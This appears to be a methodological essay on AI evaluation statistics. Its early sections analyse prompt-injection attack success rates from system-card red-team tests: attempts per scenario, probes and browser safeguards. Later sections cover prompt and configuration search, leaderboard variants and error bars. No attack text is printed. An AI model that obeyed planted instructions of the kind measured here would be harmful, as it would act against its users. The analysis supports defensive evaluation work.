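Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025), the report on the model's tests and risks published with it, includes a prompt injection test by the security company Gray Swan. Gray Swan took attacks that expert red teamers had developed against many models and kept those that worked on more than one, so the results describe strong attacks rather than typical ones. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63.0 percent after 100.

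If every goal were equally hard, with a 4.7 percent chance of success on each independent attempt, the ASR would be 38 percent after ten attempts and 99 percent after 100. The measured ASR is fairly close to that prediction at ten attempts but far below it at 100, probably because some goals are much harder than others, as with the HumanEval problems.

Two invented mixtures of goals come close to the measured figures:

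| | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured for Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | not given |
| All goals at 4.7% per attempt | 4.7% | 38% | 99% | 100% |
| 63% of goals at 7.5%, the rest at zero | 4.7% | 34% | 63% | 63% |
| 58% of goals at 8%, the rest at 0.13% | 4.7% | 33% | 63% | 89% |

The last two rows are almost identical up to 100 attempts and then separate. In one, more than a third of the goals can't be achieved with any number of attempts, while in the other, nearly all of them eventually can be. A company can't tell from the ASR at 100 attempts which of these situations it is in, and if its attackers can make 1,000 attempts, the ASR is 63 percent in one case and 89 percent in the other.

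Unequal goals may not be the whole explanation, since attempts that fail for the same reasons would also flatten the curve.

### Claude Opus 5 in 40 coding scenarios

Anthropic now publishes both kinds of ASR. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, has a coding test in which Shade, an automated attacker built by Gray Swan, tried to plant instructions in 40 scenarios with 200 attempts at each. Anthropic ran the test with and without probes, which are filters that check incoming material for planted instructions. These are the results for models that reasoned before acting:

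| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 23 of 40 | 2.09% | 15 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 0.18% | 4 of 40 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 8 of 40 | 0.41% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

For Opus 5, 0.56 percent of 8,000 attempts is about 45 successes. If the success rate had been the same in every scenario, attacks would have succeeded at least once in about 27 of them. They succeeded in 13, roughly a third of the scenarios, so some scenarios were much easier to attack than others. Successes were also uneven in a smaller test in which Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen. About 15 attempts succeeded, or 0.54 percent, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the attacker's success rate was about 7.5 percent.

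In the coding test, the attacker's success rate per attempt was less than a twelfth as high against Opus 5 as against Opus 4.8, but the number of broken scenarios fell by less than half. The per-attempt rate matters more for an attacker who targets many agents and doesn't care which ones obey. If 10,000 agents read the same planted text and each had a 0.56 percent chance of obeying it, about 56 would obey. For an attacker who wants to break into one particular company's agent and can keep trying, the more relevant figure is the 13 in 40 scenarios that were broken.

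The per-attempt and per-scenario rates can move in opposite directions. With probes on, Mythos 5 had a slightly lower rate per attempt, but attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios, up from eight. The probes are unlikely to have made any scenario easier to attack, so the increase is probably due to chance. Anthropic also attributes to chance a similar result in the screen-based test, where Opus 5 had one more successful attack in 2,800 attempts with probes than without.

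Anthropic discloses that the attacker had many attempts and had trained on the same 40 scenarios it was tested on. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. Both points suggest that the 13 in 40 figure overstates the danger. However, Shade had trained for the coding test against earlier models, and an attacker trained against Opus 5 itself might have done better.

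Comparing system cards from different months is also risky when the attacker learns. Anthropic used Shade on Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and reported attack success rates of 0.3 percent for one attempt and 10.0 percent within 200. Opus 5 appears about three times as easy to break by comparison, perhaps because Shade improved in the eight months between the two models rather than because Opus 5 is less robust.

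### A zero in the browser test

Opus 5's most quoted result came from a test of agents that use a web browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported an attack success rate of zero across 129 scenarios. That was the rate with "auto mode", Anthropic's strongest set of safeguards. Without safeguards, 3.70 percent of attempts succeeded, with at least one success in each of 11 scenarios. The tested product, Claude Cowork, always runs with some safeguards, so the zero is closer to what users of auto mode would experience. People who leave auto mode off still have probes as a safeguard, but Anthropic did not test that configuration.

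The attacker also had only ten attempts per scenario, compared with 200 in the coding test. If the 45 successes against Opus 5 in the coding test fell at random among the attempts in the 13 broken scenarios, an attacker who stopped after ten attempts per scenario would have broken only about two of the 13 on average. Zero successes in ten attempts is good evidence that a model resists an attacker with ten attempts, but weaker evidence that it resists one with 200.

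Anthropic's 2025 browser test used a different denominator. It counted only the attacks that the agent encountered, because an agent that never opens the page with the planted text hasn't been tested. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, judged which attacks had succeeded, and Anthropic warned that it sometimes reported successes that had not happened. For the 2026 test, Anthropic chose scenarios in which the agent always sees the attack and used a program to check whether the attack worked. These changes make the rate easier to interpret, but readers can't tell how much of any improvement since 2025 comes from the models.

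Gray Swan's newer benchmark lets readers compare companies. It contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios, and Anthropic reports these rates:

| Model | 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

Sol's 3.1 percent would have become 38 percent within 15 attempts if every goal had been equally easy to attack, so its successes, too, were concentrated on easier goals. Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had some, so any bias should favor the competitors. Anthropic also warns against comparing Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the rest, because red teamers had used it as a target while developing the attacks. An attack developed on one model is likely to work better on that model than on others.

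Opus 4.5's 63.0 percent attack success rate came from an older benchmark with different attacks and 100 attempts, so comparing it with Opus 5's 2.0 percent does not establish a thirtyfold improvement.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model's prompt injection results as similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every test reported. Such a summary needs the figures beside it because a model can be better per attempt and worse per scenario in the same test, as Mythos 5 with probes shows.

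### What an ASR report should state

A report should give the number of goals, the maximum number of attempts at each, and any training or helper models the attacker used. It should also say whether testers stopped at the first success. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether an attempt-level rate of 1 percent describes a model that rarely misbehaves or one that misbehaves half the time on half the goals.

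A report also needs to describe the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining success before the test, checking that the requests really are harmful, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack method. A tester could have people label a sample of outputs from each combination of model and attack, then publish the judge's true and false positive rates. If one success counts as meeting a goal, the sample should include plenty of refusals, because a tiny error rate on refusals can produce many false successes over hundreds of attempts.

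Readers also need to know whether the attacker could practice on the test scenarios or on the model itself, whether it controlled settings such as temperature, and which safeguards were on. They need to know the model's own settings too. Attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of the 40 coding scenarios when it reasoned before acting and in 38 when it didn't, while in the browser test it did worse with reasoning than without.

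Finally, the report should show the whole ASR curve, from one attempt to the full budget. He and colleagues' curves showed the reversal between TAP and repeated sampling, and Gray Swan's rates at 1, 10 and 100 attempts showed that the goals behind Opus 4.5's average varied in difficulty. Anthropic's coding results for Opus 5 include the budget, the attacker's access and both kinds of ASR, which is more than most of the jailbreak studies above provide. They leave out the rates between one attempt and 200, and how testers decided whether an attempt had succeeded.

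Outsiders can rarely fill such gaps later. Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define ASR ambiguously and leave its calculation out of the code they publish. They had to run their own experiments because existing logs weren't detailed enough to reanalyze. A table listing the goal, attempt number and judge's verdict for each attempt would let anyone recalculate the attempt-level rate, the goal-level rate and the curve, even if it left out the text of the attacks.

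## Searching for the best prompt, setting or model variant

A team can publish every attempt it made with its final prompt and still leave out the prompts it tried earlier. Teams also choose the temperature, tools, scaffold and hosting provider, and a developer may have dozens of versions of the model itself. Each combination of these choices is a configuration. Searching for a good configuration is a normal part of building a system, but the score becomes misleading when a team picks the configuration that did best on a test and then reports its result on that same test.

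### Why the best score is too high

Suppose a model would answer 70 percent of a certain kind of question correctly with any of 20 prompts, and a benchmark has 500 such questions. Each prompt's score on the benchmark will typically be off by about 2 points, so one might score 68.6 and another 71.4. The highest of the 20 scores will usually be well above 70 by chance alone.

A single prompt has a 2.3 percent chance of scoring 74 or more. If a lucky score that high counts as a success, the formula for success within k attempts gives the team a 37 percent chance of reporting at least 74 after trying 20 prompts, and a 90 percent chance after 100.

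| Equally good prompts tried | Average best score | Too high by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 73.7 | 3.7 |
| 100 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 77.7 | 7.7 |

Most of the score inflation from picking the best prompt comes from the first few prompts tried. The inflation is larger on small tests because their scores have larger errors. On 50 questions, the typical error is 6.5 points, and the best of 20 prompts scores about 12 points too high.

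The table assumes that the errors are independent. If every prompt is tested on the same 500 questions, an unusually hard set lowers all the scores together, and this shared error can't make one prompt look better than another. The true inflation is then smaller than the table shows, possibly much smaller for very similar prompts.

### Choosing on one set and scoring on another

The usual remedy is to choose using one set of questions, the validation set, and compute the final score on another, the test set. In the example, the team would run all 20 prompts on 500 validation questions, then run only the winner on 500 new ones. The winner's luck on the first set does not affect its score on the second, so its test score averages 70, the correct value.

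Some prompts really are better than others, and scoring the winner on a separate test set keeps that part of the gain. Suppose the prompts' true scores also vary, typically by 2 points. The best of 20 validation scores will be about 5.3 points above the average prompt, but only half of that gap will reflect a real difference in quality. On the test set, the winner will beat the average prompt by about 2.6 points.

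Splitting the questions into a validation set and a test set makes the reported score less precise, since a team that splits 1,000 questions evenly can report on only 500. The test set also works only once, because if the team dislikes the result, rewrites the prompt and tests again, the test set becomes another validation set. Silver (2026), in *Prompt Fiddling Considered Harmful*, calls touching the test set only once a golden rule "followed by approximately no one".

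### How far prompts and settings move a score

Rewording a prompt can change a model's accuracy on a single question a lot while barely changing its score on the whole benchmark. In the Wharton School report *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice science exam. They ran every question 100 times under each of four prompts. One prompt began "Please answer", another began "I order you to answer", and a third left out the instruction on how to format the answer.

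Changing "please" to "I order" in the prompt changed GPT-4o's success rate on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points, in either direction. With 100 runs per prompt, chance would typically account for 7 points or less. These differences balanced out over the whole exam, but leaving out the formatting instruction lowered scores overall.

A team could still raise the average by picking the better wording separately for each question, even though neither wording is better in general.

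The research group Epoch AI saw a similar pattern when it ran a newer open model, gpt-oss, on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures for *Why benchmarking is hard*. Average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The exam has only 198 questions, so the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single set-up varied about as much. But a developer who tried all the settings and published the highest score would still report a result about 3 points above the middle of the range, probably by luck.

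Scaffolds affect scores far more. On the software-repair benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 percent and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15 percent. Gaps that large would mostly persist on new tasks. The score describes the model and the scaffold together, so people who use the model with other software can't count on the same performance.

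Scores can also depend on how a tester accesses the model. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one. Epoch AI found that some companies hosting open models cut answers short or returned errors, which it scored as failures. A tester who keeps the best result from several hosts may only be avoiding broken ones, but readers still need to know which host produced the score.

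Academic papers often print their final prompts, but readers can learn little from a final prompt about the search that produced it. Silver showed this with two prompts that asked GPT-4.1 to plan a sequence of actions. He reworded one until the model solved eight of ten tasks and the other until it solved only three. Both read like sensible instructions, and he doubted that a reviewer could tell which was which. Ten tasks are too few to know how much of the gap would remain on new tasks, which makes the problem worse for a reader who sees only the better prompt and its score.

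### LLM hacking

Social scientists now use language models to label text, for example to mark which sentences in party manifestos are economically right-wing. They then test whether two parties differ. The choice of model and prompt affects the labels and therefore the p-value. Some researchers use the term "prompt-hacking" for deliberately searching for a prompt wording that gives a convenient result.

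Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how much such a search could affect a study's conclusions. They took 37 labeling tasks from published studies and had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven reasonable prompts per task. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with the models' labels and once with human labels, which they treated as correct.

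In 94.4 percent of cases where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. Where the human labels did show a difference, at least one combination failed to show it in 98.1 percent of cases, and at least one gave a significant difference in the opposite direction in 68.3 percent. These figures describe what someone could do by deliberately searching for a false result, and they depend on the size of the search. With 18 models and at least five prompts each, there are 90 or more combinations to try.

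A search limited to the seven best models could still find a false positive in 69.7 percent of cases. Those models had an average false positive rate of about 27 percent. If their errors had been independent, at least one false positive among the 35 combinations would have been almost certain in each case, so the models must often have been right or wrong about the same hypotheses.

Honest researchers who pick one reasonable configuration can also reach wrong conclusions. Baumann and colleagues averaged the rate of false positives with the rate of missed or reversed differences, and got 31 percent for the best models and 50 percent for the smallest. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. More accurate models may do better, although gains shrank as the models grew.

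Prompt style, meaning whether a prompt included examples or detailed instructions, accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in errors that their analysis could explain. The analysis explained only about 15 percent of the total variation. The small effect of style is consistent with the ease of hacking because, as with "please" and "I order", a style can make almost no difference on average while particular wordings flip particular results.

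Model-generated labels can't be checked for accuracy unless someone creates a set of correct labels to compare them with. Of 85 papers that recommended using models as labelers, 48 did not address validation. Baumann and colleagues found that testing a hypothesis on 100 human labels alone kept false positives to around 10 percent but missed more real differences. They argue that researchers who do use models should report the results under every configuration they tried.

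### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

A developer can also search over models. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical procedure turns the votes into scores, and a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64 percent of their contests.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that some developers tested several unreleased models on Arena and published the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants that Meta tested between January and March 2025, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and 10 that Google tested in the same period. Meta's total was 43 including Arena's separate leaderboard for images. The researchers disclose that several of them work for Cohere, which has models on the same leaderboard.

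To measure the advantage of submitting several variants, researchers submitted the same Cohere model to Arena twice without disclosing that the copies were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary statistical noise. That is right, since each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. But the same noise inflates the top score when the best of several variants is selected. If 27 equally good variants had scores that noisy, the highest would be about 22 points too high on average.

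Singh and colleagues also simulated the search, but they reported inconsistent gains of about 50 points from 20 variants in the main text and about 100 points from 10 in a summary box. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling toward zero as new votes came in. An 11-point lead corresponds to winning 51.6 percent of contests.

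Much of the disagreement is about how much the variants differ in quality. If they really differ, the best score will be much higher than the average, but part of that gap will be real. Arena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model. Votes cast after the release do work like a second test set.

New votes don't help if the model on the leaderboard isn't the one released to the public. Meta entered a version of Llama 4 customized to appeal to human voters. Willison (2025) quotes a statement from Arena that Meta should have made this clearer and that Arena was adding the publicly released version to the site.

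Private variants may bring a second advantage, because developers receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Cohere collected 5.9 percent of the prompts with one variant and 19.4 percent with three. Singh and colleagues found that training on Arena data greatly improved a model's results on a test made from Arena prompts. Arena answered that this test has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as the judge, so it can't predict results with human voters.

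Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit how many variants a developer could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena said its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every developer. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets developers test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares the results with them privately. It marks the score of any model tested this way as preliminary until "enough" new votes have come in, without giving a number. Waiting for new votes removes most of the effect of luck on the score, but readers still can't see how many variants a developer tried.

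### Unequal tuning and the search budget

Searching also distorts comparisons when one system is searched more than the other. Suppose two systems have the same true score of 70 and independent errors of 2 points. If a team reports the best of 100 configurations of its own system and tries only one of its rival's, its own will look 5 points better on average. If it reports the best of 100 for each, both scores will be 5 points too high on average, and the average difference will be zero.

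A team can do this without intending to. People understand their own system best and keep adjusting it while its results disappoint them. They have less reason to adjust the baseline, the existing system they are trying to beat, once it is losing. Using new questions for the final score removes the gains that came from luck, but the comparison is still uneven because tuning also produces real gains, and only the team's own system got them.

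*Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) showed that the winner of a comparison can depend on how many settings are tried for each method. It compared a simple statistical method with a neural network at classifying sentences by sentiment, using 50 random settings for each. The simple method did better on average when fewer than about ten settings were tried, and the neural network did better when more were tried. Both results are correct, but readers can't tell which applies to them if a paper leaves out the number of settings tried.

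They proposed reporting a curve that shows, for every budget n, the validation score to expect from the best of n configurations. A team can calculate the curve from scores it already has:

expected best of n = sum over all scores v of v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n]

P(V ≤ v) is the share of the team's scores that are at or below v, and the term in brackets is the chance that v is the highest of n random draws. Suppose five prompts score 60, 62, 64, 66 and 73. The curve starts at their average, 65.0, for a budget of one prompt, and rises to 67.4 for two and 70.5 for five. The curve shows readers that 73 took some luck, and that someone who tries a single prompt should expect about 65.

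The formula gives slightly low values because it allows the same score to be drawn twice. Averaging the best score over all ten pairs of different prompts gives 68.0 instead of 67.4. The unbiased pass@k estimator makes the same correction. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) examines the formula in more detail.

Dodge and colleagues could also run the calculation backward to estimate how much searching a published result had taken. For one paper, they estimated about 18 days of computing on a graphics processor, which the paper had not reported. They then checked 50 randomly chosen papers from a 2018 language-technology conference against their list of recommended details, and none included everything on it.

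The curve suits random searches, in which the order of the trials doesn't matter. Someone who rewrites a prompt by hand learns from each result, so the tenth version isn't a random draw. Silver admits he doesn't know how to report informatively on a search that consisted of varying the words until they worked. A team can at least give the number of versions it tried, the questions it tried them on, the spread of the scores, the compute it used, and the same details for the baseline. Silver also passes on a colleague's suggestion to have a model paraphrase the final prompt and to publish the paraphrases' scores next to the final prompt's score. If the score drops sharply, the final prompt's wording probably did well by luck.

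### Why reused test sets did less harm than feared

In theory, reusing a test set can greatly inflate scores. A person who knows none of the answers to a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions could fill in 100 answer sheets by flipping coins and learn the score of each. The best sheet would score about 54 percent. If the person then reversed every sheet that scored below 50 percent and took the majority answer to each question, the combined sheet would score about 60 percent on this test and 50 percent on any other.

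*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) described this kind of problem, in which each new analysis depends on earlier results, and cited the prediction contest site Kaggle as evidence of it. Contestants can check their scores on one test set many times before a second, unused set decides the winner, and the two sets of scores often differed significantly.

Later evidence from Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019) was more reassuring. They compared the public and private rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle contests and found little sign of substantial overfitting, meaning gains that exist only on the test being used.

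In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled photographs that researchers had been reusing for almost ten years. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percent on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 percent on CIFAR-10, but the models ranked in almost the same order.

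The newest models lost the least accuracy on the new photographs, though they should have lost the most if researchers had been tuning their models to the old ones. Each extra point on the old test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new test for CIFAR-10 and about 1.1 for ImageNet. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were probably slightly harder, and that reuse of the old test sets was an unlikely cause of the drop.

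One reason may be that models make similar predictions. Mania, Miller and colleagues found this tendency in ImageNet models and proved that such similarity limits overfitting. As in the example of the 20 prompts, candidates that mostly succeed and fail on the same questions share much of their error, so chance creates only small differences between their scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) explores another factor, why tests with many answer categories are harder to exploit than yes-or-no ones.

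In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) tested the forbidden practice of choosing settings by test score. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks. In each run they tried 30 random training settings and chose the best twice, once by validation score and once by test score. On CIFAR-10, choosing by test score raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, about half the typical variation between runs. In nearly half of the runs it gave no gain, almost always because both methods picked the same settings. On a benchmark of paraphrases, with a much smaller test set, the gain was 1.0 to 1.6 points. The rankings barely changed on any of the five benchmarks. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) similarly reports no overtuning in about 60 percent of searches, meaning that those searches didn't end on settings worse than ones they had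 already found.

Comparing the gain with the variation between runs makes the gain look more harmless than it is, because only the variation averages out over many runs. Fregonara and colleagues also note that random search is a weak way to exploit a test set. Their study doesn't cover prompts or people who learn from each score, and it can't measure the combined effect of many teams reusing one benchmark for years.

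The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who worked with Roelofs and Mania on their studies, has built a broader argument on results like these. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Hardt's *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) covers familiar complaints, including overfitting and skewed pictures of what models can do. Agenda Bookshop describes his main finding as being that rankings of models, more than the scores themselves, are the scientific product of benchmarks. A ranking can be correct even when the scores are wrong, if every model's score is off by the same amount.

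Epoch AI ran GPQA itself and compared its results with the scores that language model developers published between 2023 and 2025. Most matched closely, and Epoch concluded that systematic exaggeration was rare. But GPQA is simple to run, and agent benchmarks leave much more room for choosing a favorable scaffold.

Hardt's argument supports trusting rankings, but many AI claims aren't rankings. A claim that a model solves 80 percent of a set of tasks can be wrong by several points even if every rival's score is wrong by the same amount. The best CIFAR-10 model still ranked first on the new photographs, but its accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, which means its error rate nearly tripled.

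Rankings also hold only if all developers search about equally hard. On the paraphrase benchmark, the second-place model scored 85.96 percent when tuned on the validation set, behind the leader's 86.23. It scored 87.13 when tuned on the test set, and would have ranked first if only its developers had tuned that way.

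## What error bars cover and what they leave out

An error bar puts a range around a score, such as 60 percent plus or minus 7, to allow for chance. But chance affects a test score in several ways, and an error bar often accounts for only one or two of them.

The standard error is the typical distance between a measured score and the value it estimates. A 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. If testers repeated the whole measurement many times, about 95 percent of the intervals they computed would contain the true value.

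### Where chance enters

| Source of variation | Question | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of test items | How would the model do on other items of the same kind? | Compare scores across items |
| Random outputs | Would the model get the same score on the same items again? | Repeat the attempts |
| Training seed | Would the same training method produce an equally good model again? | Train several models |
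| Judge | Would another judge, or the same one again, give the same marks? | Grade the same outputs twice, or compare with people |
| Serving system | Would the score hold on another day, host or machine? | Repeat the test under those conditions |

A law firm choosing a model cares about which items were picked for the test, because its own questions won't be among them. An engineer checking whether an update broke anything can rerun the same test, and so cares mainly about randomness in the model's outputs.

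*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to the same question. Rerunning the test would change nothing, so an error bar calculated from reruns would have zero width. But a different set of 100 questions could easily have put the first model ahead, since the choice of questions alone typically moves each score by about 5 points.

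Wang objects to the confidence intervals in the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, because they reflect only the variation between runs. Version 2.0 of the benchmark has 89 tasks. If an agent solves half of them in one run, its score has a standard error of about 5 percentage points as an estimate of its performance on similar tasks in general.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in February 2026, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the larger universe of similar questions. On the science exam GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In those pairs, one model was reliably better on the exam's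 198 questions, but there wasn't good evidence that it was better at such questions in general.

The serving system is the hardest source of variation to isolate. Thinking Machines found that outputs can change with a server's load, so ten reruns in one quiet hour may vary less than ten spread over a week. *Identical Runs, Different Results* notes that users of a hosted model cannot hold these conditions constant, and that its own measurements include any changes the host made during the study. *DeltaSelect* (2026), a method for cheaper tests of coding agents, is unusually explicit that its measure covers run-to-run randomness but not variation from data, training and implementation.

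### The standard error of a score

For a test of n items with K attempts at each, the formulas of Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, give

standard error = √[(variance between items + average variance within items / K) / n]

The variance between items measures how much the model's chance of success differs across items, and the variance within an item measures how much the result changes across attempts. If the model solves an item with probability p, the variance within the item is p(1 − p). This is zero when the model always or never solves the item and highest, at 0.25, when it solves the item half the time.

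Suppose a model averages 60 percent on a 200-item test, with a variance of 0.16 between items and an average variance of 0.08 between attempts at the same item. With one attempt at each item, the standard error is √(0.24/200), or 3.5 percentage points. With ten attempts at each item, it is √(0.168/200), or 2.9 points. More attempts cannot bring it below √(0.16/200), or 2.8 points.

Adding new items reduces the standard error more than repeating attempts at the same items. With 800 attempts, a team gets a standard error of 3.0 points from four attempts at each of the 200 items, and 1.7 points from one attempt at each of 800 items.

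If the team only wants to know how the model does on these particular 200 items, the variance between items drops out of the formula. The standard error is then 2.0 points with one attempt per item and 0.6 with ten. The standard error for the same 2,000 outputs can therefore be 0.6 or 2.9 points, depending on the question, and readers can't tell which kind a report gives without an explicit label.

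Miller warns against treating the 2,000 outputs as 2,000 independent results. Doing so gives an error estimate of 1.1 points, which is far too small for new items and nearly twice as large as it should be for the same 200 items.

How much extra attempts help depends on the test. In Miller's example, the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent across items. Compared with one attempt per item, two attempts cut the variance of the score by a third, four cut it by half, and no number can cut it by more than two thirds.

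Some testers instead set the temperature to zero to remove the randomness, which Miller advises against. On true-or-false questions with the same even spread of chances, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so it gets half of the questions right every time and the other half wrong every time. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts at each question can't reduce it. The setting can also change the score itself. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports that the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4 percent of software-repair tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4 percent at zero, where its scores still varied from run to run.

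The 1.96 rule relies on an approximation that needs many test items, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against it on tests with fewer than a few hundred. For pass-or-fail results, Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends the Wilson interval, which works better when the success rate is close to 0 or 100 percent. When a model fails every item, the ordinary formula gives an interval of zero width, so such results need an upper bound instead.

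### Items that come in groups

The formula also assumes that the items are independent. The reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may miss every question about it. A clustered standard error allows for this by adding a term for each pair of questions about the same passage. The term is positive when the model does well on both or badly on both. If the model got either all or none of the questions right for every passage, each passage would count as a single item.

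Miller calculated both versions of the standard error with results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems in ten languages each, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62. On the reading test RACE-H, it rose only from 0.46 to 0.51.

Miller also invents two models, Galleon and Dreadnought, to show how this can affect a decision. Dreadnought leads on two of three tests, by 3.1 points on the programming test HumanEval and by 2.7 on MGSM, while Galleon leads by 2.5 on MATH, which has 5,000 questions. Only Galleon's lead is statistically significant when the analysis groups translations of the same MGSM question. The MGSM gap is significant if the test's 2,500 questions are treated as independent, but not when they are grouped. HumanEval has only 164 problems,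 so chance could easily produce its gap.

Newer tests have the same structure. *MuSeToM* (2026), a test of belief revision, has 2,415 records from just 221 stories. Its confidence intervals come from resampling whole stories 10,000 times, which keeps each story's records together. Repeated attempts at one item also form a group, so the 2,000 outputs above can't count as 2,000 items.

### Two models on the same items

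Many tables give each model's score its own error bar, and readers check whether the bars overlap. This comparison wastes information if both models answered the same items.

Suppose model A gets 124 of 200 items right and model B gets 110, so A leads by 7 points. If the two scores came from separate tests, the standard error of the gap would be 4.9 points and its 95 percent interval would run from −2.6 to 16.6. The result would not establish which model is better.

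Now compare them item by item. Suppose A alone was right on 22 items, B alone was right on 8, and both got the same result on the other 170. With b = 8 and c = 22, the paired standard error is

√(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

or 2.7 points. The interval now runs from 1.7 to 12.3, and A is significantly better. The scores haven't changed, but the calculation no longer allows for the possibility that A had easier questions.

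*Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026) uses this formula to compare models before and after further training. Its paired standard errors were between 18 and 91 percent of the unpaired ones. Pairing helps less when the two models disagree more often. If A alone had been right on 57 items and B alone on 43, the gap would still be 7 points, but the standard error would be 5.0, no better than without pairing. *Figurative and Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) notes that the precision of a paired comparison depends on the number of items whose result changes rather than on the size of the test.

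Wang compares two real training runs that started from the same model, one of which seemed to stay ahead on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. A z-score is the gap divided by its standard error, and a value beyond 1.96 counts as significant. When the analysis treated the two sets of results as unrelated, the gap was not significant. Pairing the results by task gave a z-score of 1.7, just short of the threshold. Also averaging each task's results over five consecutive saved versions of the model gave 3.5, which is strong evidence of a difference. The averaged result describes a stretch of training, though, so it is weaker evidence about any one saved version.

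Pairing also makes repeated attempts more useful. The same items tend to be hard for different models, so pairing cancels much of the variation between items. The remaining variation comes mostly from randomness in the outputs, which averaging can reduce. Wang found this pattern in most comparisons across more than 100,000 pairs of models. On HumanEval, the gap between two models that solve about half of the problems must be 11 points to be significant without pairing or averaging. Either technique alone lowers that to 8, and the two together lower it to between 2 and 4. In Miller's example of a test with 198 questions, the smallest gap that a paired comparison can reliably detect falls from 13.2 points with one attempt per question to 7.5 with ten.

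Readers need results for each item to run a paired comparison of two models. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalyzed nine models' scores on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, taken from Meta's report on Llama 3. Only the overall scores were public, so the analysis had to be unpaired. Of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking, three were not significant, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o. Each of the three would be significant if tested alone, but Chandrahas corrected for the 36 possible comparisons among nine models, because testing more pairs makes a chance finding more likely. A paired analysis might have found some of these gaps significant.

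### Training seeds

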